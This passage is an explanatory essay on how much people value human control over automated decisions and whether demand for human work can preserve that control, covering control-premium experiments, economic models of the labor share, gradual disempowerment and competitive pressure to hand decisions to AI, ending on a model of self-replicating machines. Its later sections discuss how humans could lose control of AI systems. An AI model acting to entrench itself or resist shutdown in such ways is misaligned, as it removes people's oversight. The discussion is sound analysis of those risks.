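# How strongly people value human control over automated decisions, and whether that is enough to preserve it

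## What it means to value human control, and how it is measured

Software now makes or shapes many choices that people used to make themselves or leave to a professional, such as which funds a retirement account holds or whether a bank grants a loan. People who value human control would rather have people make some of these choices, and will sometimes pay or accept a worse result for that. Economists call the authority to make a particular choice a decision right. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, notes that when a person does not hold this right, the decision may be left to another person, a group, an institution, an algorithm or chance.

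As AI systems keep getting better at making decisions, the disadvantages of insisting that a human decide tend to grow. To judge whether people could still want control despite this, we need to know what they value about it and how well that has been measured.

### Three preferences in one savings account

People who talk about "preferring humans" usually conflate three wishes: to decide for oneself, to have decisions about oneself made by a human rather than a machine, and to buy what a human made or provided. Someone could have one of these wishes about managing their savings without having the others.

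A saver who likes to pick her own funds on a phone app, without speaking to anybody, might refuse a professional manager, whether a person or a program, because either would take the choice away from her. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes this sort of investor, who avoids relying on a more skilled financial agent.

Her brother has no interest in picking funds and leaves his account on the provider's default setting. But he has asked to withdraw part of his pension early because of hardship. Although the decision is up to the provider, he wants it made by a person who can listen to his circumstances and has to answer for the ruling. He doesn't mind if a chatbot handles the rest of his dealings with the company.

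Their neighbor is happy for an algorithm to run her whole portfolio and would object if somebody overruled it. She still pays extra to talk to a human adviser, because she likes the conversation and finds it calming when markets fall.

The neighbor's arrangement resembles a real service from the investment company Vanguard, in which an algorithm manages the portfolio while a human adviser explains the plan and helps with matters such as taxes and estate planning. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied this service in *Algorithm Aversion*. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers mostly by workload, which is close to random, so the researchers could compare the clients of advisers with good and bad records of keeping clients. In calm markets, the advisers with good records cut clients' tendency to quit by around 23%. Clients evidently cared about the human adviser, but the adviser's effect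 was to keep them in a service where an algorithm managed their money. Investors may even want this arrangement. In survey results reported by the trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2022), clients of every generation and wealth level thought human advisers should consider automating portfolio construction.

So demand for human workers is different from demand for human decision-makers, and the two can move in opposite directions. This matters well beyond finance, because much of the optimism about people's preference for human service concerns work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses "relational sector" to mean the part of the economy where the human provider is part of the product's value. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and guides. He adds that a tailor or teacher in that sector "may still be selling relational labor to capital." A café chain, for example,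 could hire more baristas because customers like them, but let software set prices, schedule shifts and choose new sites.

Control is nominal when a person has a formal say that hardly affects the outcome. Suppose the app draws up a plan, describes two alternatives in unflattering terms and asks the saver to tap "approve." She still has the formal right to decide. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers continue to approve decisions.

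In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI before, about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, respondents often favored letting an AI agent do much of a task while a human stayed involved or had the final word. Whether having the final word amounts to control depends on what the person can see and realistically refuse.

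### Instrumental and intrinsic reasons

People can want to keep a decision for instrumental reasons, because they expect a better result, or for intrinsic reasons, because they value deciding itself. Meemann defines the instrumental value of a decision right as how much more the person values her favorite option than what she would get without the right. The intrinsic value is whatever the right is worth to her beyond that.

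Suppose the saver expects to have $10,300 at the end of the year if she chooses her own funds, and $10,000 if she uses the provider's default fund. The right to choose is then worth $300 to her for its results alone. If she would pay up to $400 to keep that right, the other $100 is intrinsic value. Now suppose an algorithm takes over the default fund and raises its expected result to $10,600. Choosing for herself would now leave her with an expected $300 less than the default, so if she still wants to choose, only the intrinsic value can explain why.

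In that sense, only intrinsic reasons survive once machines decide better. But the decisions have to be better by her own standards. An algorithm might earn higher returns while holding companies she refuses to own or nudging her toward the provider's own products. Wheeler and colleagues raise the same worry about AI agents, which can be competent and still serve a platform's commercial goals. Wanting to be able to step in when the software fails is also an instrumental reason. Such reasons may last a long time, but only until the fault behind them is fixed.

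Algorithm aversion means relying less on a machine than on another person or oneself when the machine performs at least as well. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) contrasts it with algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm. Researchers often observe these behaviors without knowing which kind of reason lies behind them. For example, a saver may avoid a good algorithm because she wrongly thinks it is bad, or because she dislikes it despite knowing it is good.

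Greig and colleagues model algorithm aversion as a combination of pessimism about how well the algorithm performs, uncertainty about its performance, and a standing discomfort with using it at all. Pessimism and uncertainty are beliefs, so experience should weaken them. Yet among experienced clients, who had seen the returns, advisers with good records still reduced quitting by about 21%, almost as much as among clients in general. The researchers conclude that discomfort matters more than pessimism. This is a reasonable inference for a draft that had not yet estimated the full model, but the study had no comparison group whose portfolios a human managed, and some clients may have stayed because they liked their adviser.

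Meemann considers three reasons people might value deciding for its own sake: a wish to bring about their own outcomes, a wish to keep other people from interfering, and a dislike of paternalism. In her laboratory experiment, the wish for self-determination mattered most, and the wish for non-interference appeared only when participants stood to lose money. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that distinguished self-reliance, independence from others, and a desire for power. In each country, self-reliance was the only significant motive.

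If that is right, self-reliance is as much a reason to turn down a human expert as it is to turn down a machine, so it doesn't support the brother's wish for a human to rule on his pension request. That wish must rest on another reason, such as the chance to be heard.

### Putting a price on control

The control premium is the amount, in money or expected earnings, that a person gives up to keep the right to make a decision, beyond the right's instrumental value. The instrumental value is what the right is worth to her for its results. To measure the premium, researchers need both her willingness to pay, meaning the most she would give up to keep the right, and a way to subtract the instrumental value.

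The simplest tool is a price list. The researcher shows the saver a column of offers to keep the choice for $1, $2, and so on up to, say, $20. On each line, she either pays or gives up the choice. The most she is willing to pay lies between the last price she accepts and the first she refuses. The researcher then draws one line at random and carries it out, so any of her answers could take effect. Price lists are easy to follow, but the steps between prices limit how exact the answer can be, and the range of prices may influence what she considers a sensible answer. Some people also switch back and forth between paying and giving up the choice, so their answers don't give a single figure.

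Researchers can get the figure directly by asking for a bid. The saver names the most she would pay, the researcher draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Since her bid doesn't affect the price, she does best by naming her true maximum. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. It works only if participants understand this, and someone who treats it as ordinary haggling will bid too low.

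Bids can also measure the human-made premium, the extra amount a buyer will pay for something because a human made or provided it. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on art prints described as involving different amounts of AI. A high bid for the human-made print shows that the bidder values its human origin, but not that they want a human to make decisions.

Neither a list nor a bid removes the instrumental value by itself. Meemann removes it beforehand by having participants identify pairs of lotteries they liked equally, and then asking what they would pay to choose between the two themselves. Since they preferred neither lottery, the right to choose had no instrumental value, and whatever they offered for it reflected its intrinsic value. However, if someone slightly preferred one lottery without saying so, part of her offer was for getting that lottery. Meemann also leaves open whether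 people value a right they must buy as highly as one they already hold. This matters for automation because people often start out holding the decision, and someone then offers to take it over.

Owens and colleagues used choices between bets instead. Participants looked at quiz questions for 15 seconds each and estimated their own chances of answering correctly and a partner's chances of answering his. Later they chose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner, and the bet paid $20 if the person they chose got a question right. Someone who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, but still bet on herself, gave up $2 in expected winnings by her own estimates. Without the separate estimates, overconfidence could have explained the same choice.

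The researchers think this method understates the premium, because the screen reminded participants of their own estimates and made a bet on the less likely answer look foolish. Another group, who chose without making any estimates, bet on themselves more often, although overconfidence could account for some of that. The design also can't show how people choose between themselves and a machine, since the alternative was another participant. And it measured how much people valued a payoff that depended on their own performance, which is close to, but not the same as, valuing a decision right.

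In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had one participant, the principal, either run a project or delegate it to another, the agent. More effort made success more likely, and the principal stated the lowest effort from the agent for which she would delegate. At that level, she was indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option was a gamble with known odds and prizes. The researchers later showed her both gambles again, without mentioning who had been in charge, and asked how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. If she valued the gamble from keeping control at $10 and the one from delegating at $12, then control itself was worth $2 to her, because she had earlier treated the two options as equal. Most participants placed a positive value on control.

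The method is clever because the researchers don't need to know what the principal believed about the agent or how she felt about risk. But her decisions also set the agent's earnings, so part of the $2 could reflect pleasure in having power over another person. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* gives evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out for this game.

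Researchers can also ask people what they would pay or choose in a hypothetical situation. The answers are called stated preferences, while choices with real consequences show revealed preferences. A single survey can cover medical advice, grief and household budgets, which no laboratory experiment can. But respondents give up nothing by answering generously, and they may never have faced the choice. It also matters what the question was about. Wheeler and colleagues asked about one-time and monthly payments for automating a task, and a low figure could mean that a person values doing the task herself or that she thinks the software is overpriced.

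### When a person keeps control

A delegation model is a formal model in which people or firms choose between keeping a decision and handing it to an AI system. In the basic version, a person keeps control as long as its intrinsic value, meaning what control is worth to her apart from its results, exceeds what she gives up to keep it. She gives up the better result the AI would have produced, along with any extra time or fees. A saver with an intrinsic value of $100 keeps picking her own funds when the algorithm would earn her $60 more a year, and stops when it would earn her $300 more. This rule shows why people can really value control and still hand it over completely.

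The rule also depends on what the person believes she is giving up. If she doesn't believe the algorithm is better, or never compares the two, she may keep control when she would give it up if she knew what she was losing. How much people value control over AI in particular is still poorly measured. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate that would act for them spoke of staying "in control." The study suggests that this feeling could outweigh the economic gains from delegating, but leaves measuring it to later work.

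There are three views on whether people's preference for humans can preserve human control. The most hopeful is that the preference is strong and lasting enough to do so, though the closest arguments to this, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026) and in Imas's essay, are mostly about jobs. Others accept that the preference is real but expect it only to delay the loss of control, because turning down a better machine costs more and more, while the amount people will pay is limited. Skeptics doubt that people have much of a preference. They can point to earlier research, cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, in which people's willingness to use an algorithm depended more on whether they thought it worked than on whether it made them uneasy.

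## The view that demand for people will keep people involved

People who hold the hopeful view expect AI to make most goods and services very cheap. They think consumers will then spend more of their money on things they want other people to provide, and they offer this mainly as a reason not to expect mass unemployment. Imas, quoted in Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026), says the usual fear about AI and jobs "gets the structural economics backward."

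If this is right, people would still have paid work in a world of very capable machines. That is not a claim about who makes decisions, but it is natural to hope that people would stay in charge of that world too.

### Jobs that machines could have taken long ago

Some jobs have survived for decades alongside a machine that could do them. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, collects examples in the group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Pianists are one example. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, and people who couldn't play could operate it by pumping the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, but player pianos have almost disappeared.

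Recordings were a more serious threat to musicians' jobs. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronized sound to feature films in 1927, cinemas stopped hiring musicians, who campaigned against "canned music." Yet more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Many of them are not very good, but people still pay to hear them in bars when they could listen to Johnny Cash at home for almost nothing.

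Ozimek finds the same thing in restaurants. In 2013, Chili's put tablets on the tables of 125 restaurants so diners could order and pay without a waiter. Thousands of restaurants have since done the same, but the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect the job to shrink by only 1% over a decade. At Olive Garden, a waiter greets diners and checks on them even if they do everything else on the tablet. The most expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets and often employ more people per table.

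The piano is a better example than waiters, because the machine did replace the player. A tablet can't carry plates or clear a table, so restaurants would need waiters even if diners disliked them. Ozimek also cites 3.2 million cashiers and 67,500 travel agents, but these figures don't show how many people have left those jobs, or whether the rest remain because customers like them. A reader of the essay calculated that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown more than four and a half times, so there are now fewer musicians per person.

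Imas tells a similar story about Starbucks. The company automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive thought customers were staying longer because of better seating, ceramic mugs and handwritten notes from baristas. Only the notes depend on a barista, so some of the appeal may have come from the seating and mugs.

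Still, the examples make it hard to believe that a job vanishes as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. But Ozimek accepts that better quality or lower cost can outweigh the human touch, as happened with cinema musicians and handmade furniture. People still sell handmade furniture at craft fairs, but it makes up a tiny part of the market.

### Cheaper goods and richer buyers

Imas goes further and argues that demand for people will grow. He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made farms more productive and food cheaper. But people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries.

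He expects AI to do the same to everything a machine can make. A family might spend $40,000 a year on such things, and $10,000 on music lessons, restaurant meals and other services it wants from people. If AI halves the price of the machine-made goods, the family can buy everything it bought before and have $20,000 left over. If it then spends $15,000 of this on more lessons and meals out, and $5,000 on more machine-made goods, it has more of both, but the share of its budget spent on human services rises from 20% to 50%.

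Whether families will divide their savings like this depends on each good's income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%. A good takes up a growing share of the budget only if its income elasticity is above 1. Imas thinks this is true of the relational sector. In the EIG essay, Ozimek makes the weaker claim that the human touch appears to be a normal good, one that people buy more of as they get richer. He admits that evidence is hard to find. A normal good's share of the budget can still shrink if spending on it grows more slowly than income.

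Imas's main evidence comes from economic history. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) modeled the movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. Workers might have moved because some things became cheaper relative to others (a price effect) or because people became richer and wanted different things (an income effect). In a 2019 version of the paper, Comin and colleagues attributed over 75% of the change to income effects, the figure Imas quotes.

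Comin and colleagues changed the figure to "over 73%" in a June 2020 version, where they explain how they calculated it. Income effects account for 98% of the shift their model predicts between agriculture and manufacturing within countries. For services relative to manufacturing, income effects alone account for 84% and price effects alone for 27%. These add up to more than 100% because incomes and prices moved together. Attributing all of the overlap to price effects leaves 73% for income effects.

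They also found that, for the average American household, the elasticity was 0.37 for agricultural goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. The tilt toward services was about as strong among households above the median income as among those below it. This supports Imas's argument, because it suggests that the shift toward services doesn't soon end as people get richer.

Economists disagree about the size of the income effect. An earlier model by Timo Boppart, using American data, gave income and prices roughly equal roles. A bigger problem for Imas is that "services" covers both a hairdresser and a bank's website. Until recently, most services needed human workers whether or not customers cared about having them, so more demand for services meant more demand for human work. The history shows that people change what they buy as they get richer, but not whether they will still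 choose a person when a machine can provide the service.

To fill this gap, Imas points to what rich households buy now. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. These categories are imperfect measures of demand for people, since entertainment includes televisions as well as concert tickets. But they show that the argument applies to more than artists. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services.

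He also has a theory of why people wouldn't tire of human services as they tire of food. Following the philosopher René Girard, he argues that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. Nobody can satisfy this desire permanently, since it depends on comparison with others. His experiments suggest that human-made things satisfy it better than AI-made ones. Alfano and Maffettone (2025) similarly argue in *A world without work?* that technology need not reduce the demand for human labor as long as people care about their social status. If machines could make every ordinary luxury for free, owning one would impress nobody, but other people's time would still be scarce, so people could show off by buying it.

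Imas expects spending and jobs in rich countries to move toward the relational sector, and human work to remain a substantial part of the economy. But he thinks the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to human work, may well fall. He cites work by the economist Joachim Hubmer in which technological forces push it down even as richer households favor labor-intensive goods. Imas is more worried about poorer countries, many of which earn their income by making commodities for rich ones.

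### How a mild preference could dominate spending

People might spend most of their money on human work even if they don't care about it very much. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows this with a small example. It concerns human-intrinsic goods, which a machine cannot supply by definition because human involvement is part of what the buyer wants. One such good is a concert by a human violinist, which a robot can't supply even if it plays perfectly.

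Suppose that people's satisfaction, u, depends on what machines supply, K, and on human labor, L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this sum, people can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human labor, however much of either they have. So the preference for people is mild. Someone with plenty of machine-made goods could live very well without any human labor, and the first small amount of K is worth ten times as much as the first small amount of L.

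Machines can multiply much faster than people, so let K grow while L stays at 1. In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to its marginal utility, which is the satisfaction people would get from a little more of it. This is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for labor. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives the amount people spend, so:

labor share = Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

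To make the prices easier to compare, the table below fixes the price of a unit of labor at $100.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of one unit of K | Total spent on K | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 9% |
| 5 | $18.32 | $92 | 52% |
| 10 | $0.12 | $1.23 | 99% |

When K goes from 5 to 10, people get twice as many machine-made goods, but each unit becomes almost 150 times cheaper, so they spend far less on them in total. Their taste for concerts hasn't changed, but they have so much of everything else that they would rather have a little more music than another car.

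The result depends on satisfaction from machine-made goods having a limit. Trammell points out that the labor share would still approach 100% with any other function in place of 10(1 − e^(−K)), as long as it keeps rising toward a limit by smaller and smaller amounts. If satisfaction instead grew like a logarithm, which has no limit, each doubling of K would exactly halve its price. People would then spend the same amount on machine-made goods however many there were, and the labor share would stay the same.

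The example also shows why rich and poor people might buy different things. Suppose K is 5 per person and almost everyone has the same budget. At the resulting prices, someone with less than 38% of that budget would buy no human labor, because machine-made goods give her more for her money. Someone with an enormous budget would spend about five-sixths of it on human labor. Imas sees this pattern in household spending.

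According to the Forethought essay, standard economic models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single output that people can either consume or turn into new machines. In these models, human work keeps a high share of income only if it remains essential both for making machines and for satisfying consumers, which seems unlikely once machines can build other machines. Many models also assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way, which rules out luxuries.

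However, Trammell argues against relying on the example. He expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in the labor share but not prevent it, partly because inventors will keep finding new machine-made products that raise the ceiling.

### From human work to human control

If Trammell's example came true, human workers would earn 99% of all income at K = 10, but the formula for u implies that machine-made goods would provide about 94% of people's satisfaction. People would spend very little on these goods because they were cheap, but would still depend on them for food, housing and transport. Whoever directed the machines would have a great deal of power. Farming is already a small version of this, since it employs few people but everyone relies on it.

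In Imas's mechanism, people move out of the sectors that machines take over. A warehouse manager who becomes a music teacher has a job that customers want a human to do, but she no longer runs the warehouse. Neither Imas nor Ozimek claims that demand for music teachers would keep a human in charge of the warehouse. An argument that demand for human workers preserves human control would need further premises.

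One assumption behind this view is that customers want a person's decisions as well as her company. Imas comes closest to saying this when he lists judgment, along with attention, memory, warmth and presence, among the things people value in teachers, nurses and therapists. A patient who values a nurse's judgment has a reason to object when software overrules her, but one who values her warmth may be content for her to explain what the software has decided. Vanguard's clients, similarly, like having a human adviser while an algorithm runs the portfolio. Ozimek recalls a restaurant that employed two men just to open the front door and greet customers by name. Their jobs may be very hard to automate, but they involve almost no authority. If people buy human time to display their status, they may well want more work of this kind, in which the customer gives the orders.

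Customers would also have to care about people they never meet. The pianist, the waiter and the barista work in front of the customer, and a craftsman's work is visible in what he sells. But customers rarely meet the person who decides where a company builds its next factory. The Forethought essay notes that machines will produce machines unless people have a strong preference for human involvement deep in the supply chain, and nothing in Imas's or Ozimek's examples suggests that they do. Some important decisions, such as how an army uses its weapons, don't involve a paying customer.

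Moral objections could protect these decisions more directly. The examples so far have been of preference limits on automation, where people prefer to have a human do something. They may admire the skill, as chess fans do when they watch players whom any good computer could beat, or they may want someone who can feel for them. A moral limit exists where people believe a human *ought* to do the task. Many people believe this about sentencing criminals and deciding to kill in war. Some say only a human can be responsible for such a decision, and others think a defendant should be judged by a fellow human. The man who wanted a person to answer for the ruling on his pension also had a moral reason.

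Moral limits concern the decision itself, and people can write them into law. A law can require a human judge even if most defendants would choose the cheaper machine, so the requirement doesn't depend on how much each defendant would pay for a human.

But some moral limits would hold up better than others as machines improve. Someone who wants a human judge because humans can explain their rulings should change her mind if a machine explains its rulings better. Someone who thinks only a person may punish another person has no such reason to, although she might doubt her principle if the machine were much fairer. And a court could obey the law by having a judge sign whatever the software recommends, leaving the judge with only nominal control.

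Jobs might also protect control indirectly, through the money people earn. Trammell thinks that many people worry about the labor share of income because it affects how concentrated influence over the future will be. If most income went to ordinary workers, they could buy shares in the companies that own the machines, or fund political campaigns. But the labor share would have to be high and widely spread. Imas doesn't promise that it will be high, and Trammell warns that most of what remains could go to a few star entertainers. Workers would also lose some of the power they now have from being able to strike, because a musicians' strike, for example, would stop concerts but leave power stations running.

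The argument about jobs also assumes that people keep some political control. People who lose their work to machines can't buy more music lessons unless they have another source of income. Imas has argued elsewhere that an economy could shrink if the owners of machines had all they wanted and everyone else had nothing to spend, though he now thinks the endless desire for exclusive things makes this less likely. In the EIG essay, Ozimek proposes redistributing income and subsidizing wages, and says a richer country could afford it. He considers this a political problem and expects demand for the human touch to surge if politicians solve it. Solving it requires voters who can still get their government to act for them, so his argument can't also show that they will keep that power.

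## The view that preferences only slow the loss of human control

People who hold this view agree that many of us prefer human teachers, musicians and judges and will pay extra for them, but they doubt that this preference can withstand machines that keep getting cheaper and better. Philip Trammell makes the economic argument in the Forethought essay. Other writers add that people who earn little will have little influence over the economy, and that competition will push companies and armies to hand decisions to AI even if their leaders would rather not.

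If machines can do all human jobs and greatly outnumber people, human workers could end up with good wages but a tiny share of total income. Trammell, who isn't predicting that wages will fall, compares human workers to Italians. Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would on their own, but everyone else put together earns far more than they do.

### Other things that stay scarce

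In Trammell's concert example, human labor came to dominate spending because it was the only thing machines couldn't multiply. In practice, many other things are scarce too. Nobody can make more natural beaches or ancient artifacts, airspace for private jets is limited, and a company with a patent can restrict the supply of its product. Any of these could take up a growing share of spending, and some start from a larger share than performers do. Mining makes up 1.2% of the American economy, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%.

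People also buy some things to beat a rival. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their use of AI lawyers, neither is closer to winning, but either would be at a disadvantage if it alone cut back. Trammell calls these contest goods, and includes marketing, cybersecurity and weapons among them. In the simplest case, each side cares only about its share of the total. Doubling the total then halves the price, so people spend the same amount however plentiful the good becomes. That steady spending would be enough to stop the labor share from approaching 100%.

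Contests can also take up a shrinking or growing share of spending. Once both sides in a lawsuit have made every good argument, more lawyers add little, so legal spending should shrink relative to other spending. But if the larger army nearly always wins, each country has as much reason to buy its millionth drone as its first, and military spending could take up a growing share of the economy.

Finally, some people may never run out of uses for machines. Someone who wants to live for thousands of years could keep spending on medicine, and a philanthropist who thinks happy artificial minds are valuable could keep creating them.

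### What an hour with a human costs

Trammell's second argument is about time. Someone who goes to a concert can't spend the same evening on something else, so the concert costs her more as the alternatives improve. He writes her satisfaction as:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the fraction of her time, between 0 and 1, that she spends on something a human provides. K is the quantity of machine-made goods she has, and N measures how good they are. She gets 1 unit of satisfaction if she spends all her time on what humans provide, and N(1 − e^(−K)) if she spends it all on what machines provide. Once the second amount is more than 1, every hour with a human leaves her worse off, so she turns the human down even if he charges nothing.

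Suppose N is 2. When K is 0.5, a life spent on machine-made things is worth about 0.79, so she prefers humans. When K reaches 1, that life is worth about 1.26, and she stops seeing humans altogether. But if N is 0.9, she always prefers humans, because no quantity of machine-made goods can raise the value to 1. So the argument works only if machines offer better experiences, not just cheaper ones.

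Trammell points out that few people would go back to traveling on slow, bumpy horses even if the ride were free. Similarly, someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver just because it costs nothing. The same is true of goods that use up something limited, such as appetite or space at home. A human-cooked dinner, for example, replaces one that might be healthier and taste better.

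The taxi is an easy case, because many passengers never wanted the driver's company. Friendship or therapy would be harder to replace. The formula also treats every hour with a human as equally valuable, which is why the woman in the example switches all at once. If her first hour each week with a music teacher means much more to her than the tenth, she may keep that hour and drop the rest.

Trammell doesn't apply the argument to decisions, but it applies to some more than others. An applicant who wants a human to review her loan gives up none of her own time, while a saver who picks her own funds gives up her evenings. If the other things she could do with those evenings keep getting better, she may hand her savings to an algorithm even if the algorithm never improves.

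### New products and the labor share

In his third argument, Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. The economist notices that people, who produce horses, cheese and yurts, will eventually have enough of all three. He predicts that they will then spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on songs. Trammell thinks this is mostly because inventors created new goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could make up for.

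To include new products, he changes the formula from the concert example:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is now the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, and each new kind of product raises it. L is again the quantity of human labor, which we can fix at 1. As before, prices are proportional to marginal utility, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−1) for labor.

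Suppose inventors raise N in step with K, so that K/N is always 1. Then a unit of machine-made goods always costs the same as a unit of labor. People buy K units of machine-made goods and one unit of labor, so the labor share is 1/(1 + K). The table compares this with a world where N stays at 10 because nobody invents anything.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labor share if N stays at 10 | Labor share if N grows with K |
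|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

So the outcome depends on how quickly new products raise the ceiling. When K grows from 10 to 100, N has to slightly more than triple to keep the labor share from rising above 9%. If N only doubles, the labor share rises to 35%. Trammell has no estimate of how fast N will grow. He relies on the long history of invention and the huge number of things advanced AI might invent.

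He also draws on Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the recent history of the US labor share, which Imas cites. Hubmer found that richer households prefer labor-intensive goods and that capital goods, such as machinery, had become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Either of these could have kept the labor share up as the country grew richer, but it fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to companies continually finding new uses for capital. He calls this a "race between preferences and technology," in which technology has had the larger effect in recent decades.

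Trammell and Imas argued about this finding in the comments under Imas's essay. Imas reads Hubmer as showing that growth draws spending toward human work while technology pushes it the other way. That fits his forecast that human work may earn a smaller share of income but remain substantial. He adds that rich people can already choose from a vast range of automated products but still spend heavily on human services.

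Trammell replied that someone could have said much the same in the Dark Ages, when the rich also spent more than the poor on handmade things. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but we spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks our middle class may spend less on the human touch than the medieval rich did, because it has so many other things to buy. Likewise, the middle class of the future may spend less on it than today's billionaires do.

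Imas thought performers were the wrong test. He argued that in much of the relational sector, software could take over routine tasks and leave human contact as the main thing customers pay for. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a lot.

Neither way of counting settles the matter. Counting only performers' wages leaves out the nurse whose patients value her company. But she is also paid to give injections and check charts, and until machines can do those things, we can't tell from her salary what patients would pay for her company alone. Trammell's argument is stronger for the distant future, since nobody can learn from what people buy today how they will respond to products that don't exist yet. Imas could still be right that human work will remain a large part of the economy for a long time.

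### Consumers who have no income

If most income goes to the owners of machines, ordinary people could lose both money and influence over what the economy produces. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their spending and labor. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labor. Cafés sell the coffee people like because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because employers need their work.

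Consumers also steer the economy deliberately when they boycott companies or buy products that fit their values, and workers do so when they refuse to join an industry they consider harmful. An industry staffed by AI wouldn't need those workers. Similarly, a customer who would pay more to deal with a human-run bank can't influence banks once she has no money to deposit.

People could lose influence even while they grow richer. Suppose households account for $70 of every $100 spent. If their spending doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they account for $140 of every $10,000, or 1.4%. Households can buy twice as much as before, but businesses have little reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

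A reader of Imas's essay raised a related worry about the relational sector. A few rich owners can use only a limited number of waiters and childminders. If everyone else competes to serve them, the result might be a "feudalistic economy of relational labor."

This argument assumes that households don't own the machines. If they do, much of the other spending in the example is their own investment. The argument also concerns a situation that has never existed, because every economy so far has depended on human workers. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this and say it is why people overlook how much that dependence protects them.

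### Why each handover looks reasonable

Even a wealthy person may be unable to keep control if her competitors give it up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control this way without anyone wanting to surrender it.

The owner of a food wholesaler, for example, might want humans to make the purchasing decisions. At first she uses AI only to write emails and draft orders. Then she notices that waiting for a buyer to approve each order means missing good prices, so she lets the software place small orders itself. Her suppliers automate too and start changing their prices every minute, so her buyers can't keep up with large orders either. A few years later, the experienced buyers have retired and nobody at the company knows how to do the job without the software. Each step saved time or money, and none felt like giving up control of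 the business.

A business owner could refuse to hand decisions to AI, but that might cost her more than she can afford. Suppose she sells $100 million worth of food a year at a profit of $2 million, and a rival lets AI do all its buying and cuts its prices by 3%. If she matches those prices and keeps her human buyers, she earns $3 million less and loses $1 million a year. Even if she were willing to give up her entire profit to keep humans in charge, which would be a very large control premium, she would still go out of business.

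Hendrycks and colleagues think that decisions to hand control to AI systems will become harder to reverse. Shutting the systems down would be like shutting down the power grid, since people's livelihoods would depend on them. Armies face harsher pressure to automate, because a general who insists on human decisions may lose to one who doesn't.

This is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer little evidence about how fast it would happen or in which industries. The argument also depends on AI alone making better decisions than people who use AI. Competition erodes human control much less when a rule binds every competitor. If the law requires every pharmacy to have a human pharmacist check prescriptions, no pharmacy can get ahead by dropping the check. A country can make such a rule for its own pharmacies far more easily than countries can agree on one for their armies.

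### Machines that make machines

People might lose out even if they owned every company and could unplug any machine. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) present a model in which AI ends up producing nothing except more AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss this model in *An Economy of AI Agents*.

In the model, each machine uses electricity to make copies of itself and goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed, and each machine lasts for one round of production. People do best when every machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and uses the rest of its electricity to make goods for them. But software errors occasionally produce a machine that makes slightly more than one copy. Its copies inherit the error, as animals inherit mutations.

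If buyers can see exactly how each machine's software behaves, the market can contain the problem because they can refuse to pay for the faulty machines. A company that owns a faulty machine then earns nothing from the extra copies, so it doesn't give the machine enough electricity to make them.

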